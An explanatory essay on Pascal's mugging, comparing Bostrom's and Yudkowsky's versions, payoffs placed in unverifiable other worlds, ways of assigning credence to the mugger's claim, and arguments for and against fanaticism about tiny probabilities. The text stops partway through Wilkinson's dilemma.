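# Pascal's mugging with payoffs in other worlds that cannot be checked

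## The two original muggings and the theory they test

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a person should choose when she is uncertain of the outcome. A stranger asks her for a small payment and claims that if she pays, he will bring about an enormous benefit or prevent an enormous harm. She thinks he is almost certainly lying. But she judges gambles by multiplying the value of each result by its probability, and the stranger can name a result so large that even a tiny chance of it outweighs the payment. Her own method therefore implies that she should pay. This looks absurd to most people, and philosophers disagree about whether and where the reasoning fails.

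The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom rewrote it as a three-page dialogue, *Pascal's mugging*, for the journal *Analysis* in 2009. People often tell the two as one story, but they test different things. Bostrom's mugger exploits a probability his victim has already agreed to, while Yudkowsky aimed his version at a formal rule for setting probabilities in the first place.

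### Expected utility

A credence is the probability that a person gives to a claim, from 0 (no confidence) to 1 (certainty). A utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is, in units called utils. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. According to expected utility theory, a rational person chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

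*Pascal's Wager* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a coin bet to show how to decide by expected utility. A player pays $1 and receives $3 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so she ends up either $2 richer or $1 poorer. If she values every dollar equally, the expected utility of playing is (2 × 1/2) + (−1 × 1/2) = 1/2. The expected utility of not playing is 0, so she should play. If the prize were $2, both options would have an expected utility of 0, and she could choose either.

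Utility usually isn't proportional to money, because an extra coin matters less to a rich man than to a poor one. It also need not be selfish, since a person can assign high utility to the survival of strangers. The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. She most prefers to be dry with free hands, then dry with an umbrella, then wet. Two sets of utilities can rank these outcomes in the same order, yet one implies that she should take the umbrella and the other that she should leave it at home. So anyone who can make the utility of a single outcome more extreme can change what she ought to do, and both muggers use this method.

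### Bostrom's dialogue

Bostrom's victim is Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician. A mugger demands Pascal's wallet and threatens to shoot him, but Pascal points out that the mugger has no gun. The mugger realises he has forgotten it and offers a deal instead. If Pascal hands over the wallet now, the mugger will come to his house tomorrow with twice its value. Pascal declines, and declines again at ten times the value. The mugger then asks how likely he is to keep a promise, and Pascal suggests 1 in 1,000. The mugger responds by offering 2,000 times what is in the wallet. At those odds, Pascal would get back twice what he handed over, on average.

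Pascal has a good answer to this. He might put the chance of seeing 100 livres tomorrow at 1 in 1,000, but his credence in 20,000 livres is much lower, since he doubts that the mugger even has that much. His credence falls as the promise grows, and it does not need to fall far. Paying the 10 livres in his wallet for a chance at 20,000 is a losing bet once the chance drops below 1 in 2,000. Sensible people treat large promises of money this way, and it works because everyone has a rough idea of how much money a mugger could get.

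The mugger now switches from money to utility. He has heard that Pascal maximises expected utility and counts utility in happy days of life, and Pascal confirms it. Pascal's utility is unbounded, meaning that there is no limit to how good an outcome can be, and doubling the number of happy days always doubles their value. He also has no aversion to risk and does not count later days for less than earlier ones. The mugger says he may not need these last two admissions, but they make things easier. He then claims to have magical powers that let him give Pascal any finite amount of money or utility he chooses to promise.

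Pascal does not believe the mugger, who asks him only to put a probability on the claim. The mugger argues that the claim is possible, that Pascal is fallible, and that a pale, dark-eyed man dressed entirely in black who calls himself an "Operator of the Seventh Dimension" is not a typical mugger. Pascal puts his credence in the powers at one in a quadrillion, or 10^-15. The mugger then asks for the probability that he has the powers and will also use them to keep any promise he makes tonight, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10^-16. He therefore thinks that if the man were an Operator of the Seventh Dimension, there would be about a one-in-ten chance that he would keep his promise.

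With this answer Pascal gives up the defence that served him against the 20,000 livres. He has named one credence for every possible promise before hearing which promise the mugger will make, so it can no longer fall as the promise grows. The rest is multiplication. The 10 livres in the wallet are worth one happy day to Pascal, which the two men agree to call 1 util. An offer of 10 quadrillion happy days (10^16) would be exactly fair, since 10^-16 × 10^16 = 1 util, the price of the wallet. The mugger says that he is feeling generous and offers 1,000 quadrillion days, or 10^18:

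10^-16 × 10^18 utils = 100 utils

100 utils − 1 util for the wallet = 99 utils

Pascal admits he sees no flaw in the mathematics. He asks whether the deal is legitimate, and the mugger calls it foreign trade and mentions the orphans of the Seventh Dimension. Pascal hands over the wallet.

A lower credence would not have made Pascal safer. If paying loses him 1 util and his credence in the mugger's promise is p, paying has the higher expected utility whenever the offer exceeds 1/p utils. If he had said 10^-30, the mugger could have promised 10^32 happy days and reached the same surplus of 99. The argument requires a credence above zero that stays fixed as the offer grows, or at least shrinks more slowly than the offer grows. Bostrom's Pascal concedes this in conversation, and a reader may well think that he should not have. It is harder to say whether he had a principled reason to refuse,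 and that question had troubled Yudkowsky two years earlier.

### Yudkowsky's version

Yudkowsky's mugger demands five dollars and claims to have magic "from outside the Matrix", the simulated world of the 1999 film. He means that our universe is a computation inside a larger one, where he has all the computing power he needs. If his victim refuses, he says he will use a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people.

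The arrows are a notation for very large whole numbers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth introduced. One arrow means raising to a power, which is repeated multiplication. Each further arrow means repeating the operation before it:

- 3^3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27
- 3^^3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987
- 3^^^3 = 3^^(3^^3), a tower of powers of three that is 7,625,597,484,987 layers tall

Nobody could write out 3^^^3 in ordinary digits, because it has far more digits than the known universe has atoms (about 10^80). The mugger's number, 3^^^^3, is the result of applying the triple arrow to 3 and 3^^^3.

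To assign a probability to the mugger's story before any evidence comes in, Yudkowsky used Solomonoff induction, a mathematical form of Occam's razor, the maxim that simpler explanations deserve more belief. The description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, of a hypothesis is the number of bits (ones and zeroes) in the shortest computer program that expresses it. The hypothesis's starting probability is two to the power of minus that length, so each extra bit halves it. A starting probability assigned this way is called a complexity prior.

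The later essay *Pascal's Muggle* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives an example of how strict this prior is. A hypothesis that takes 20 bits to specify starts with a probability of 2^-20, or about one in a million. Raising it to roughly even odds takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,048,576 to 1, meaning evidence that is that many times more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Ordinary observations can provide evidence this strong. Anyone who flips a coin 20 times and writes down the results ends up believing in a particular sequence that had a prior probability of one in 1,048,576.

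The mugger's story is short in English, but a program for it would be much longer than 20 bits. It would have to specify a world able to run enormous simulations, our own world as one of them, and a man inside ours who is in constant contact with an operator outside. The story's prior is therefore far smaller than its few words suggest. But the rule bases the prior on the program's length, not on the time or memory the program uses when it runs. A program that computes 3^^^^3 is very short, so threatening 3^^^^3 people instead of a hundred adds only a few bits.

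Suppose, for illustration, that the whole story takes a million bits to describe. The prior is then 2^-1,000,000, or about one in 10^301,030. Even 3^^4, which is far smaller than 3^^^^3, has about 3.6 trillion digits, and multiplying it by the prior removes only about 300,000 of them. Yudkowsky's own illustration is a decimal point followed by enough zeroes to fill the Bible and then a 1. Multiplying 3^^^^3 by that fraction still leaves, for all practical purposes, 3^^^^3.

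He posed this as a problem for a machine. A person would dismiss the mugger as a philosopher trying to make some quick money. But if someone built an AI that calculated description lengths and acted on the results, tiny differences between the probabilities it assigned to outlandish scenarios would determine everything it did, unless they happened to cancel exactly. The fate of the actual Earth would have almost no influence on its actions. The AI would have no way to reject this result as unreasonable, because it would do nothing beyond the calculation.

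Yudkowsky did not claim to have a solution. He wrote that he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than pay the five dollars, but he could not say what standard he was using to judge the machine's answer wrong. He considered also penalizing hypotheses for the computing time and memory they require, but called this a hack. It would remove the problem, but it would also favour the theory that the galaxies are small lights on a painted backdrop, because that universe takes less memory to compute. He had discussed a variant with three colleagues in the summer of 2006 without solving it, and he published the post partly to ask philosophers for a solution.

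### The difference from Pascal's wager

Both stories take their name from an argument in Pascal's *Pensées*. Pascal held that reason cannot settle whether God exists, but that everyone must still live either as if God exists or as if God does not. A person who wagers for God gains an infinite reward if God exists and loses something finite if not. If her credence that God exists is p, the expected utility of wagering for God is p times infinity, plus a finite amount, which is infinite for every p above zero. The expected utility of wagering against God is finite (on the usual reading, which leaves out infinite punishment). So she should wager for God even if she strongly doubts that God exists.

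Much of the criticism of this argument concerns the infinite reward. Some philosophers hold that infinite utility makes no sense, or that a human being could only ever enjoy a finite amount of it. Others, including Antony Duff and Alan Hájek, accept the infinite reward but deny that the conclusion follows. Suppose a person tosses a coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is still infinity, so tossing the coin has the same expected utility as wagering for God outright. Going out for a hamburger also has infinite expected utility if there is some chance that she will end up wagering for God anyway, so expected utility gives her no reason to prefer any one of these options.

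Neither objection touches the muggers. Bostrom's Pascal does say that he has begun to doubt the mathematics of infinity, and the mugger assures him that his powers are strictly finite. Half of a finite number is smaller than the whole: if Pascal tossed a coin to decide about the wallet, his expected gain would drop from 99 utils to 49.5, and paying outright would beat the coin. (The many-gods objection, that some other deity might reward the opposite choice, does not need infinity and has a counterpart against the mugger.)

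Making the payoff finite also weakens the mugger's position. In the wager, lowering p doesn't help the doubter unless it reaches zero, but against a finite payoff a small enough credence is a complete defence. The mugger needs his victim's credence to fall more slowly than his promises rise, so the size of those promises matters.

### How large the payoff must be

In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky complained that Bostrom's figure was too small. Bostrom's mugger offers 10^18 happy days, and Yudkowsky was willing to assign a probability below 1 in 10^18 to a random stranger having such powers. A complexity prior easily gives a probability that low. The table shows how long a description must be for the prior to reduce an offer's expected value to one life (or one day, in Bostrom's case).

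| Size of the offer | Description length that offsets it |
|---|---|
| 10^18 (Bostrom's offer) | about 60 bits |
| 10^80 (atoms in the observable universe) | about 266 bits |
| 10^100 (a googol) | about 332 bits |
| 10^(10^100) (a googolplex) | about 3.3 × 10^100 bits |
| 3^^^3 | a tower of powers more than 7.6 trillion layers tall |

A victim can reasonably think that a full account of the mugger's home universe, his powers and his motives would take more than 332 bits, and if she does, she can justifiably turn down a googol lives. She cannot justify turning down a googolplex in the same way, because the description would need at least a hundred billion billion times as many bits as there are atoms in the observable universe, and nobody believes that the mugger's story is that complicated.

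The mugger's gain depends on where he adds digits. If he adds an arbitrary digit to the end of his number, the number becomes about ten times larger, but describing the digit takes about 3.3 more bits, which makes the prior about ten times smaller, so the expected payoff barely changes. If he adds the digit to an exponent, the description again grows by about 3.3 bits, but the number rises to roughly its tenth power. Yudkowsky says that a payoff needs at least two exponentiations to grow faster than a penalty that is a single exponential. Beyond that point, the problem arises even without a mugger, because an agent's sum over all such hypotheses may not converge.

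The complaint is fair as a statement of what Yudkowsky had meant, but it damages the dialogue less than he suggests. Bostrom's Pascal volunteers a credence of 10^-16 without using a complexity prior, and a quintillion days is more than enough to outweigh those odds. Bostrom's version therefore works against anyone whose credence stays fixed as the offer grows, though a complexity prior would have protected such a person at Bostrom's figures. Yudkowsky's version works against someone who already has that prior and follows it strictly.

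Yudkowsky also regretted that people had begun to call any charity's or cause's appeal to very high stakes a Pascal's mugging, even when the probability was not low. He held that stakes no larger than the visible universe, with its 10^80 atoms, do not raise the problem. A googolplex lives would not fit in the visible universe, so a mugger who offers that many has to place them outside it.

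## Payoffs in another world and why they cannot be checked

Yudkowsky's mugger threatens people in a computer outside our simulation, and Bostrom's does his magic in the Seventh Dimension. Placing the payoff in another world lowers the victim's credence in the mugger's claim, because she must now believe in that world as well as in him. But it does so only once. He can then raise the payoff as far as he likes, and she has lost most of her usual ways of catching a liar.

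### What the mugger gains

If the mugger promises a payoff inside our own universe, the victim can object that 10^80 atoms are far too few to make a googolplex of people. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave a similar answer to the St Petersburg game, an old puzzle about a bet with no upper limit. The player tosses a coin until it first lands tails and wins 2^n rubles, where n is the number of heads before that. The chance of exactly n heads is 1/2^(n+1), so each possible n adds half a ruble to the expected prize. There is no largest n, so the expected prize is infinite. Jeffrey replied that anyone who offers this game is a liar, because he is pretending to have an indefinitely large bank. If the house can pay at most 2^40 rubles, about a trillion, the expected prize is only 21 rubles.

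*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) continues Bostrom's dialogue, and its mugger explains why this answer does not work on him. The St Petersburg house had to produce a coin and show that it could pay out some money. The mugger shows nothing, and Pascal knows of no limit on what the mugger could deliver. Pascal cannot appeal to physics either, because if our world is a simulation, the physics we know describes the program and may tell us little about the machine running it. To dismiss an offer of a googolplex lives on physical grounds, a victim would need her doubt about our physics to be less than one in a googolplex. Past estimates of the size of reality do not support that much confidence. Yudkowsky remarks in *Belief in the Implied Invisible* (2008) that reality keeps turning out to be larger than people thought.

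The victim also cannot observe the outcome when the payoff is in another world. If a man promises to bring back double the contents of a wallet tomorrow and fails to appear, his victim learns not to pay him again. A mugger who promises payoffs in another world can return every night with the same offer. Even after a hundred payments, the victim has no new reason to doubt him, because her own life looks the same whether or not he kept his word. She cannot withhold part of the money until he delivers, or ask his earlier victims how their bargains turned out. Hiller and Hasan's mugger suggests a standing offer, under which Pascal could wire him 1,000 livres whenever Pascal liked.

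Finally, nobody has any experience of beings who run universes. When Bostrom's Pascal guessed that the chance of an ordinary repayment was 1 in 1,000, he could at least draw on what people know about muggers. In the comments under Yudkowsky's 2007 post, one reader argued that the threat deserves some weight because people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Another answered that if the mugger really has powers from outside the Matrix, generalisations about people may not apply to him, and if he doesn't, he has opened the conversation with an outrageous lie to get money. The missing track record helps the mugger less than the missing limit or the hidden outcome, because it leaves the victim without evidence for either a very low credence or a higher one.

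### Who gains or suffers, and who finds out

No buyer can check a future payment when she hands over her money, even if a bank has promised it. The variants of the mugging differ in what she could learn later.

| Variant | Who gains or suffers | Where | Would the victim find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's threat of 2007 | 3^^^^3 simulated people, whom the mugger kills if she refuses | A computer outside our universe | Never |
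| Yudkowsky's offer of 2013 | A googolplex of simulated people, whom he saves if she pays | Simulations run from the mugger's universe | Never |
| Bostrom's main offer | Pascal, who gains 10^18 happy days | Pascal's own life | Yes, but only after paying |
| Bostrom's orphans | Children who benefit from the money, "very many" of them | The Seventh Dimension | Never |
| A threat against copies | Simulated duplicates of the victim, possibly including her | A simulation | Only if she is one of the copies |
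| An offer nobody has voiced | Whoever she imagines | Wherever she imagines | Never, if she imagines them in another world |

Bostrom's main offer is different because only the magic happens in another world. Pascal himself would live the happy days and notice them, but he could never check more than a small part of the promise while it still mattered. A quintillion days is about 2.7 quadrillion years, or some 200,000 times the present age of the universe. If Pascal were in good health on his two-hundredth birthday, he would have excellent evidence that the mugger had done something remarkable, but almost none that it would last a quintillion days. If the mugger had lied, Pascal would find out as his ordinary life came to an end. The orphans in Bostrom's dialogue are more like Yudkowsky's simulated strangers, since Pascal will never meet them, but they play no part in the calculation.

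A threat against copies of the victim gives her a personal stake in a world she cannot see. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with Self-Locating Belief* (2004), Adam Elga imagines a Dr. Evil who learns that someone has made a duplicate of him. The duplicate's experiences are just like his own, so he cannot tell which of the two he is. Elga argues that he should give equal credence to each possibility. A threat to hurt the duplicate is then, for all he knows, a threat to hurt him. But Dr. Evil has learned that the duplicate exists, while a mugger's victim has only a stranger's word for it, so the even split applies only within the small part of her credence that she gives to the mugger's story.

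The problem can arise even if nobody makes an offer. In *Strongmanning Pascal's Mugging*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, Pentashagon (2013) tried to make the mugger's offer harder to refuse. A reader called Kindly replied that the scariest version has no mugger, because anyone can form the hypothesis that sending Kindly five dollars will save 3^^^3 people "in the matrix" from torture. That hypothesis is almost certainly false, but so is the mugger's story. Yudkowsky answered that this was the real core of the problem and that he was surprised Bostrom had left it out. *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, by the philosophers Hájek and Jackson, applies the idea to a crowded stadium. There is some chance that a person there who has never spoken to you would repay your wallet with an astronomical reward, so by this reasoning you should give it to him, and then do the same with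 the next person. A comment in the forum thread *Alternate approaches to Pascal's Mugging* argues that if a few familiar sentences that are easy to say hardly change the probability, whoever is vulnerable to the mugger could mug herself without his help.

Suspicion of the mugger does not help in the silent versions. A victim may have good grounds for thinking that the man in the alley is after her money, but she has none for thinking the same of a stranger in a stadium who has asked for nothing.

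### Power, honesty and the number

For the payoff to arrive, the mugger must have the power he claims, he must use it as he promised, and the number must be as he stated it. The victim's credence in the payoff is the product of three credences:

credence in the payoff = (he has some such power) × (he keeps his word, if he has it) × (the number is right, if he has the power and means to keep his word)

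Bostrom's Pascal estimated how likely the mugger was to have the power he claimed and to keep his promise, but not how likely that power was to stretch to the amount promised. He in effect set that last probability to 1, because the mugger had asked him about a power to deliver any finite amount. A more careful Pascal would allow that a real Operator of the Seventh Dimension might be able to grant at most a thousand extra years.

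A demonstration of power affects the three factors very differently. In *Pascal's Muggle*, the mugger tears a hole in the sky after the victim refuses him. People on the next street scream, and an image of the mugger seated at a keyboard appears above the city. Any sane observer would raise her credence that he has extraordinary powers from almost nothing to almost certainty, but she would learn much less about his honesty. He says he wants a video of the event for a decision theory conference, but she has only his word for that motive.

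She has learned very little about the number. The hole in the sky would look the same whether the mugger's machine had room for a thousand more people or for a googolplex, so the likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses is about 1, and seeing the hole gives her no reason to favour the larger number. She does learn a lower bound on the machine's capacity. If it is simulating our whole universe in detail, it has room for at least 10^80 atoms, but that is very little support for a claim about a googolplex of people.

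The victim in the story draws this distinction herself. She says she can believe that the man is a Matrix Lord, the story's name for someone who runs our world from outside, but she still denies that he will save a googolplex people. Yudkowsky wrote the scene to make her look ridiculous, and she does, because her starting credence is so low that no human experience could change her mind. But she is right to separate the man's power from the number of people he says he will save. It is her being "absolutely, absolutely, absolutely confident" he is lying about the number that is ridiculous, since what she saw in the sky is not evidence about it either way.

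The mugger's incentive to exaggerate is a good reason to expect a lie, but it does not make a lie certain enough to outweigh the number of deaths he threatens. One reader of Yudkowsky's 2007 post argued that even someone who really could destroy a large hidden population with less effort than it takes to earn five dollars would do well to exaggerate its size and ask for six dollars, or ten. The reader concluded that the victim learns nothing from a number too large for anyone to confirm. Another reader replied that a man who can truthfully say 3^^^3 has no need to exaggerate, and that the victim cannot tell which kind of man she has met. Suppose she is so sure he is lying that she gives him only a one in the square root of 3^^^3 chance of telling the truth. The expected number of deaths is then 3^^^3 divided by its own square root, which is the square root of 3^^^3 and still unimaginably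 large.

### Whether she can dismiss what nobody can observe

A blunter reply is that the calculation should exclude claims nobody could ever check. On this view, if the mugger's people can never affect the victim's experience, they do not exist for her purposes.

In *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, written six months after his post on the mugging, Yudkowsky tests this rule on a photon. Someone sends the photon into one of the great voids between clusters of galaxies. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, eventually nothing that happens to the photon can affect the sender, even in principle. A person who treats the unobservable as unreal would have to say that the photon vanishes at that moment. Physics is simpler if the photon continues to exist, because its disappearance would violate the conservation of energy and require an additional law of nature to remove photons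 once they can no longer affect their senders.

A reader objected that the dispute is empty, since both sides expect the same experiences. The best answer is an example Yudkowsky added to the essay, in which a ship leaves at nearly the speed of light to found a colony in a distant supercluster. By the time it arrives, it will have crossed the cosmological horizon, and the colonists will be unable to send any message back. People on Earth must decide whether the happy lives in the colony are worth a sacrifice to launch the ship. Anyone who thinks the ship stops existing when it crosses the horizon should refuse to contribute, and should also be willing to let it leave with a fault that will kill the passengers after the crossing. Two people with identical expectations about their own experience can therefore disagree about what to do.

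So the blunt rule is false, but we have better reason to believe in the ship's passengers than in the mugger's people. Yudkowsky distinguishes the implied invisible from the additional invisible. The ship's survival is implied by laws that people have tested in many other ways, so anyone who believes the laws already believes in the ship. In his essay *The Fabric of Real Things*, he adds that we can trace a chain of causes to the ship, because we saw the shipyard that built it. No tested law implies that a man in an alley is holding a googolplex of people in a computer. That would be an additional invisible, a further fact about the unseen that nothing seen supports, and Yudkowsky says that in practice we should never need such beliefs.

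Yudkowsky's rule gives the victim a reason not to believe the mugger, but not a reason to leave his claim out of her expected-utility calculation. In its stricter wording, the rule says that an additional invisible should keep its prior probability unaltered, and under a complexity prior that probability is above zero. Yudkowsky concedes that the rule fails in theory for exotic cases, such as a race of undetectable demons who will torture 3^^^3 victims for a year, in a place nobody can inspect, if you ever say the word "Niblick". He could think of no case where it fails in human practice. He may well be right about that, but Pascal's mugging is deliberately constructed as an exotic case.

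### Zero, infinitesimal, imprecise and undefined credences

Even if the victim cannot dismiss the claim as meaningless, she might still give it a credence that makes it harmless. Hájek and Jackson go through the candidate credences for Pascal's wager, and each has a counterpart in Pascal's mugging.

The simplest credence to give the mugger's claim is zero. Zero times any payoff is zero, so the size of the payoff makes no difference. Zero is the right credence for an impossible promise. Hiller and Hasan's Pascal worries that "any promise" might include a round square chocolate cake, and the mugger agrees to promise only what is possible. But a person who gives zero to something possible can never correct the mistake, because evidence changes a credence by multiplying the odds, and zero multiplied by anything is zero. Yudkowsky pointed out in his reply to Kindly that she would never believe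 the mugger, whatever he showed her. Many philosophers therefore accept regularity, the principle that only impossibilities may have a credence of zero. Hájek and Jackson add that we should hesitate to give zero even to some claims that may be impossible. Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is either necessarily true or necessarily false, but nobody has proved which, so certainty either way would be rash.

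Regularity has a well-known difficulty. The probability that a radium atom decays at exactly noon is zero, since noon is one instant among a continuous infinity of them, yet the atom could decay then. A probability of zero therefore need not mean certainty that something won't happen. This does little to justify the victim in assigning zero to the mugger's claim, however. Standard probability theory cannot give every instant in an hour a positive probability, but it can give one to every whole number the mugger might name, for example a half to the first, a quarter to the second, and so on. Since the mathematics doesn't force her to choose zero, she would have to defend it as a judgement about the evidence. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, takes this approach and defends being extremely confident or even certain that the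 mugger is lying or mistaken. The difference between extreme confidence and certainty matters here, because a large enough number can outweigh any fixed credence above zero, however small.

Giving the mugger's claim an infinitesimal credence seems to let one refuse him without ruling the claim out. An infinitesimal is a positive quantity smaller than every positive real number, and some extended number systems include them. This approach works better against the mugger than against Pascal's wager. The wager offers an infinite reward, and the philosopher Sylvia Wenmackers has shown that the product of an infinitesimal credence and that reward depends on which infinitesimal and which infinity one has chosen. The mugger says that his powers are finite, and an infinitesimal multiplied by any finite number is still infinitesimal, so his offer is worth less than the smallest coin in the wallet.

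Giving the mugger's story an infinitesimal credence satisfies regularity, but it leaves the victim almost as unable to learn from evidence as if her credence were zero. If the mugger tears open the sky and the evidence favours his story by a googol to one, her credence is still infinitesimal, because an infinitesimal multiplied by a googol is infinitesimal. She also needs to justify choosing an infinitesimal in the first place. Wenmackers considers whether an infinite range of possible gods could justify an infinitesimal credence in any one of them, and there are also doubts about whether human beings can have infinitesimal credences at all. Spreading credence evenly over infinitely many possible promises would give the mugger's promise an infinitesimal share, but a promise to help ten people would get the same share as a promise to help a googolplex, and the smaller promise surely deserves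 more.

Perhaps the victim has no exact credence. Hájek and Jackson ask how likely it is that your neighbour has a can of tuna in the pantry. Most people could not give an exact figure such as 0.6432, and might not even know whether the probability is above one half. Some philosophers represent this uncertainty with a range of probabilities. Suppose Pascal's range for the mugger's promise runs from 0 to 10^-16. With Bostrom's offer of 10^18 days, the expected gain from paying then ranges from −1 to 99 utils, so the theory no longer requires him to pay.

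But it doesn't tell him to refuse either. He needs a further rule for choosing when the range includes both gains and losses, and whether he keeps his wallet depends on how cautious that rule is. The defence also fails if the range starts anywhere above 0, because the mugger can then raise his offer until paying is better on every credence in the range. If the range starts at 0, defenders of regularity will object as they did to a plain zero. Hiller and Hasan's Pascal tries a range that goes down to "infinitesimally above zero", and the mugger asks him what that means.

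The case for imprecise credences is stronger when the threat involves copies. In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, Weatherson objects that principles like Elga's usually confuse risk with uncertainty. A fair coin involves risk, because we know the chances. A person who wonders whether she is a duplicate may not know any chances, and splitting her credence evenly would treat her ignorance as if it were knowledge of them. If Weatherson is right, a threat against copies can no longer rely on a probability of one-half, though the victim still has to decide what to do.

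Taken further, the same thought suggests that the mugger's claim has no probability at all, a view the statistician William Briggs defends in *Pascal's Mugging Is Silly*. He argues that a claim is probable only relative to some evidence, and that "the mugger might pay me" is not evidence because it is equivalent to saying that he might or might not. Pascal would have to add a premise of his own, such as that the man has an honest face and that people with honest faces sometimes keep strange promises. Briggs also doubts that anyone would believe the mugger even if he promised only a dollar and a half. This doubt is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument, because anyone who finds a promise hard to believe has already judged it improbable. Pascal also has plenty of relevant evidence, including everything he knows about muggers and the laws of nature.

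Suppose the probability is undefined anyway. The expected utility of paying is then undefined too, and Hájek and Jackson observe that nothing can be greater or less than an undefined quantity. The mugger can no longer prove that paying is best, but Pascal can't prove that keeping his wallet is best either, so he escapes the argument only by giving up the theory's advice. The problem is also hard to confine to the mugger's offer. If unvoiced offers have no probability either, and some such offer might depend on anything a person does, then buying insurance or carrying an umbrella has no defined expected utility. Hiller and Hasan's mugger asks Pascal what other states of affairs he would refuse to give probabilities for, and why. Pascal admits that he has no independent reason for refusing in this case. He says he would begin to wonder whether he could give a probability to anything, and hesitantly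 starts to reach for his wallet.

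## The case for paying

Even if the victim has to give the mugger's promise some small positive credence, she can deny that a tiny chance of an enormous good is worth more than a small good she is sure to have. She would be wrong if fanaticism is true. This is the thesis that for any sure good, however great, and any probability above zero, however tiny, there is a finite prize so large that having that probability of winning it is better than the sure good. Defenders of the thesis use the name too, although it sounds like an insult. Some of their arguments do not assume expected utility theory, so the victim cannot avoid fanaticism just by giving up that theory.

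### Fifty thousand trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a person on her deathbed. God gives her a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works with a probability of 0.999, and she agrees, because ten times as much life seems well worth a one-in-a-thousand risk. He then offers her 100 years at a probability of 0.999^2, and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and cuts the probability by 0.1%.

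| Trades made | Years of happy life | Probability that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | about 0.998 |
| 693 | 10^693 | about 0.5 |
| 36,823 | 10^36,823 | about 10^-16 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | about 2 × 10^-22 |

Each trade looks good, but together they exchange a certain year of life for almost certain death that night, and few people would say the last ticket is better than the first. Bostrom's Pascal gave the mugger's promise a credence of 10^-16, so he faces the same odds as someone who has made about 36,800 of these trades.

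*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) builds a similar chain from the lives of strangers, so the argument does not depend on what a very long life would be like. The chain starts with saving one life for certain, then moves to saving 10^10 lives with a probability of 0.999999, and then 10^(10^10) lives with a probability of 0.999999^2. The exact rate at which the prize grows does not matter, because the chain requires only what Wilkinson calls Minimal Trade-Offs, the principle that some large enough increase in the prize can make up for some slight fall in its probability.

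### The price of each way out

The paradox arises from three beliefs: each ticket is better than the one before it, the last ticket is not better than the first, and betterness is transitive, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. These beliefs cannot all be true, and Beckstead and Thomas argue that giving up any of them has serious drawbacks.

Someone who decides that the last ticket is better accepts fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. She then has trouble with infinite prizes. If she prefers a tiny chance of some finite prize to a sure good, she should also prefer the same chance of an infinite prize, which is better still, so she prefers any chance of an infinite prize to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a distant civilisation whose members are almost certain that infinite value is impossible. They can spend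 their resources on building a utopia or on researching how to achieve infinite value. If they are fanatics, they will probably spend nearly everything on the research, and each failure will make them more certain that the research is hopeless without giving them a reason to stop.

Someone who refuses one of the trades avoids this, but she must say that at some point in the chain, no prize, however large, could make up for a 0.1% lower probability. Smaller steps would not help her, because a finite number of them would still lead from certainty to any probability above zero. Beckstead and Thomas call her position timidity and use a raffle to show how odd it is. The golden ticket has a probability of 0.1 of coming up, and if it does, a machine will save 1,000 lives. An engineer offers a different machine that saves 10,000 lives when it works and 999 when it fails, with a failure rate of 1%,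 which is surely an improvement. The next machine saves 100,000 lives when it works and 998 when it fails.

After 1,000 such improvements, the machine saves 10^1003 lives when it works and nobody when it fails. The chance of saving anyone has dropped from 0.1 to 0.099. A person who thinks that no number of lives could make up for that drop has to reject at least one of the improvements. But each one multiplies the number of lives saved by at least ten with a probability of 0.099, and reduces it by one with a probability of 0.001.

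A third option is to keep every trade, reject the last ticket and give up transitivity. But if the devil laid out all 50,001 tickets at once, the dying woman could not choose a best one, because for every ticket there would be another she preferred. She would also be willing to trade her way down the whole chain, pay to get her first ticket back, and start again. Beckstead and Thomas leave the detailed discussion of this option to the philosopher Larry Temkin. They are not inclined to accept it, but they say a reader could fairly become more confident in it, since they have found new problems only for the other two options.

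### Wilkinson's dilemma

Wilkinson admits that a reader may find it easier to refuse one trade than to accept fanaticism. His stronger argument uses a principle he calls Scale Independence, which says that if one gamble is at least as good as another, it remains so when every value in both is multiplied by the same positive number. If saving one life for certain is better than a 0.9 chance of saving two, then saving 1,000 for certain is better than a 0.9 chance of saving 2,000. The principle fails for money, since utility usually isn't proportional to money, but Wilkinson applies it to moral value. He also assumes totalism, the view that an outcome's value is the sum of the value in all the lives it contains, so the thousandth life saved counts for as much as the first.

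Suppose a woman rejects fanaticism and says that a 10^-16 chance of a prize, however large the prize, is never better than saving 1,000 lives for certain. She then has to say how such chances compare with smaller sure goods, such as saving one life.

If she says that a 10^-16 chance of saving V lives is better than saving one life for certain, for some large enough V, she violates Scale Independence. That principle lets us multiply both sides by 1,000, so a 10^-16 chance of saving 1,000 × V lives would have to be better than saving 1,000 for certain. But she has just denied that any prize at those odds could be better than saving 1,000 lives.

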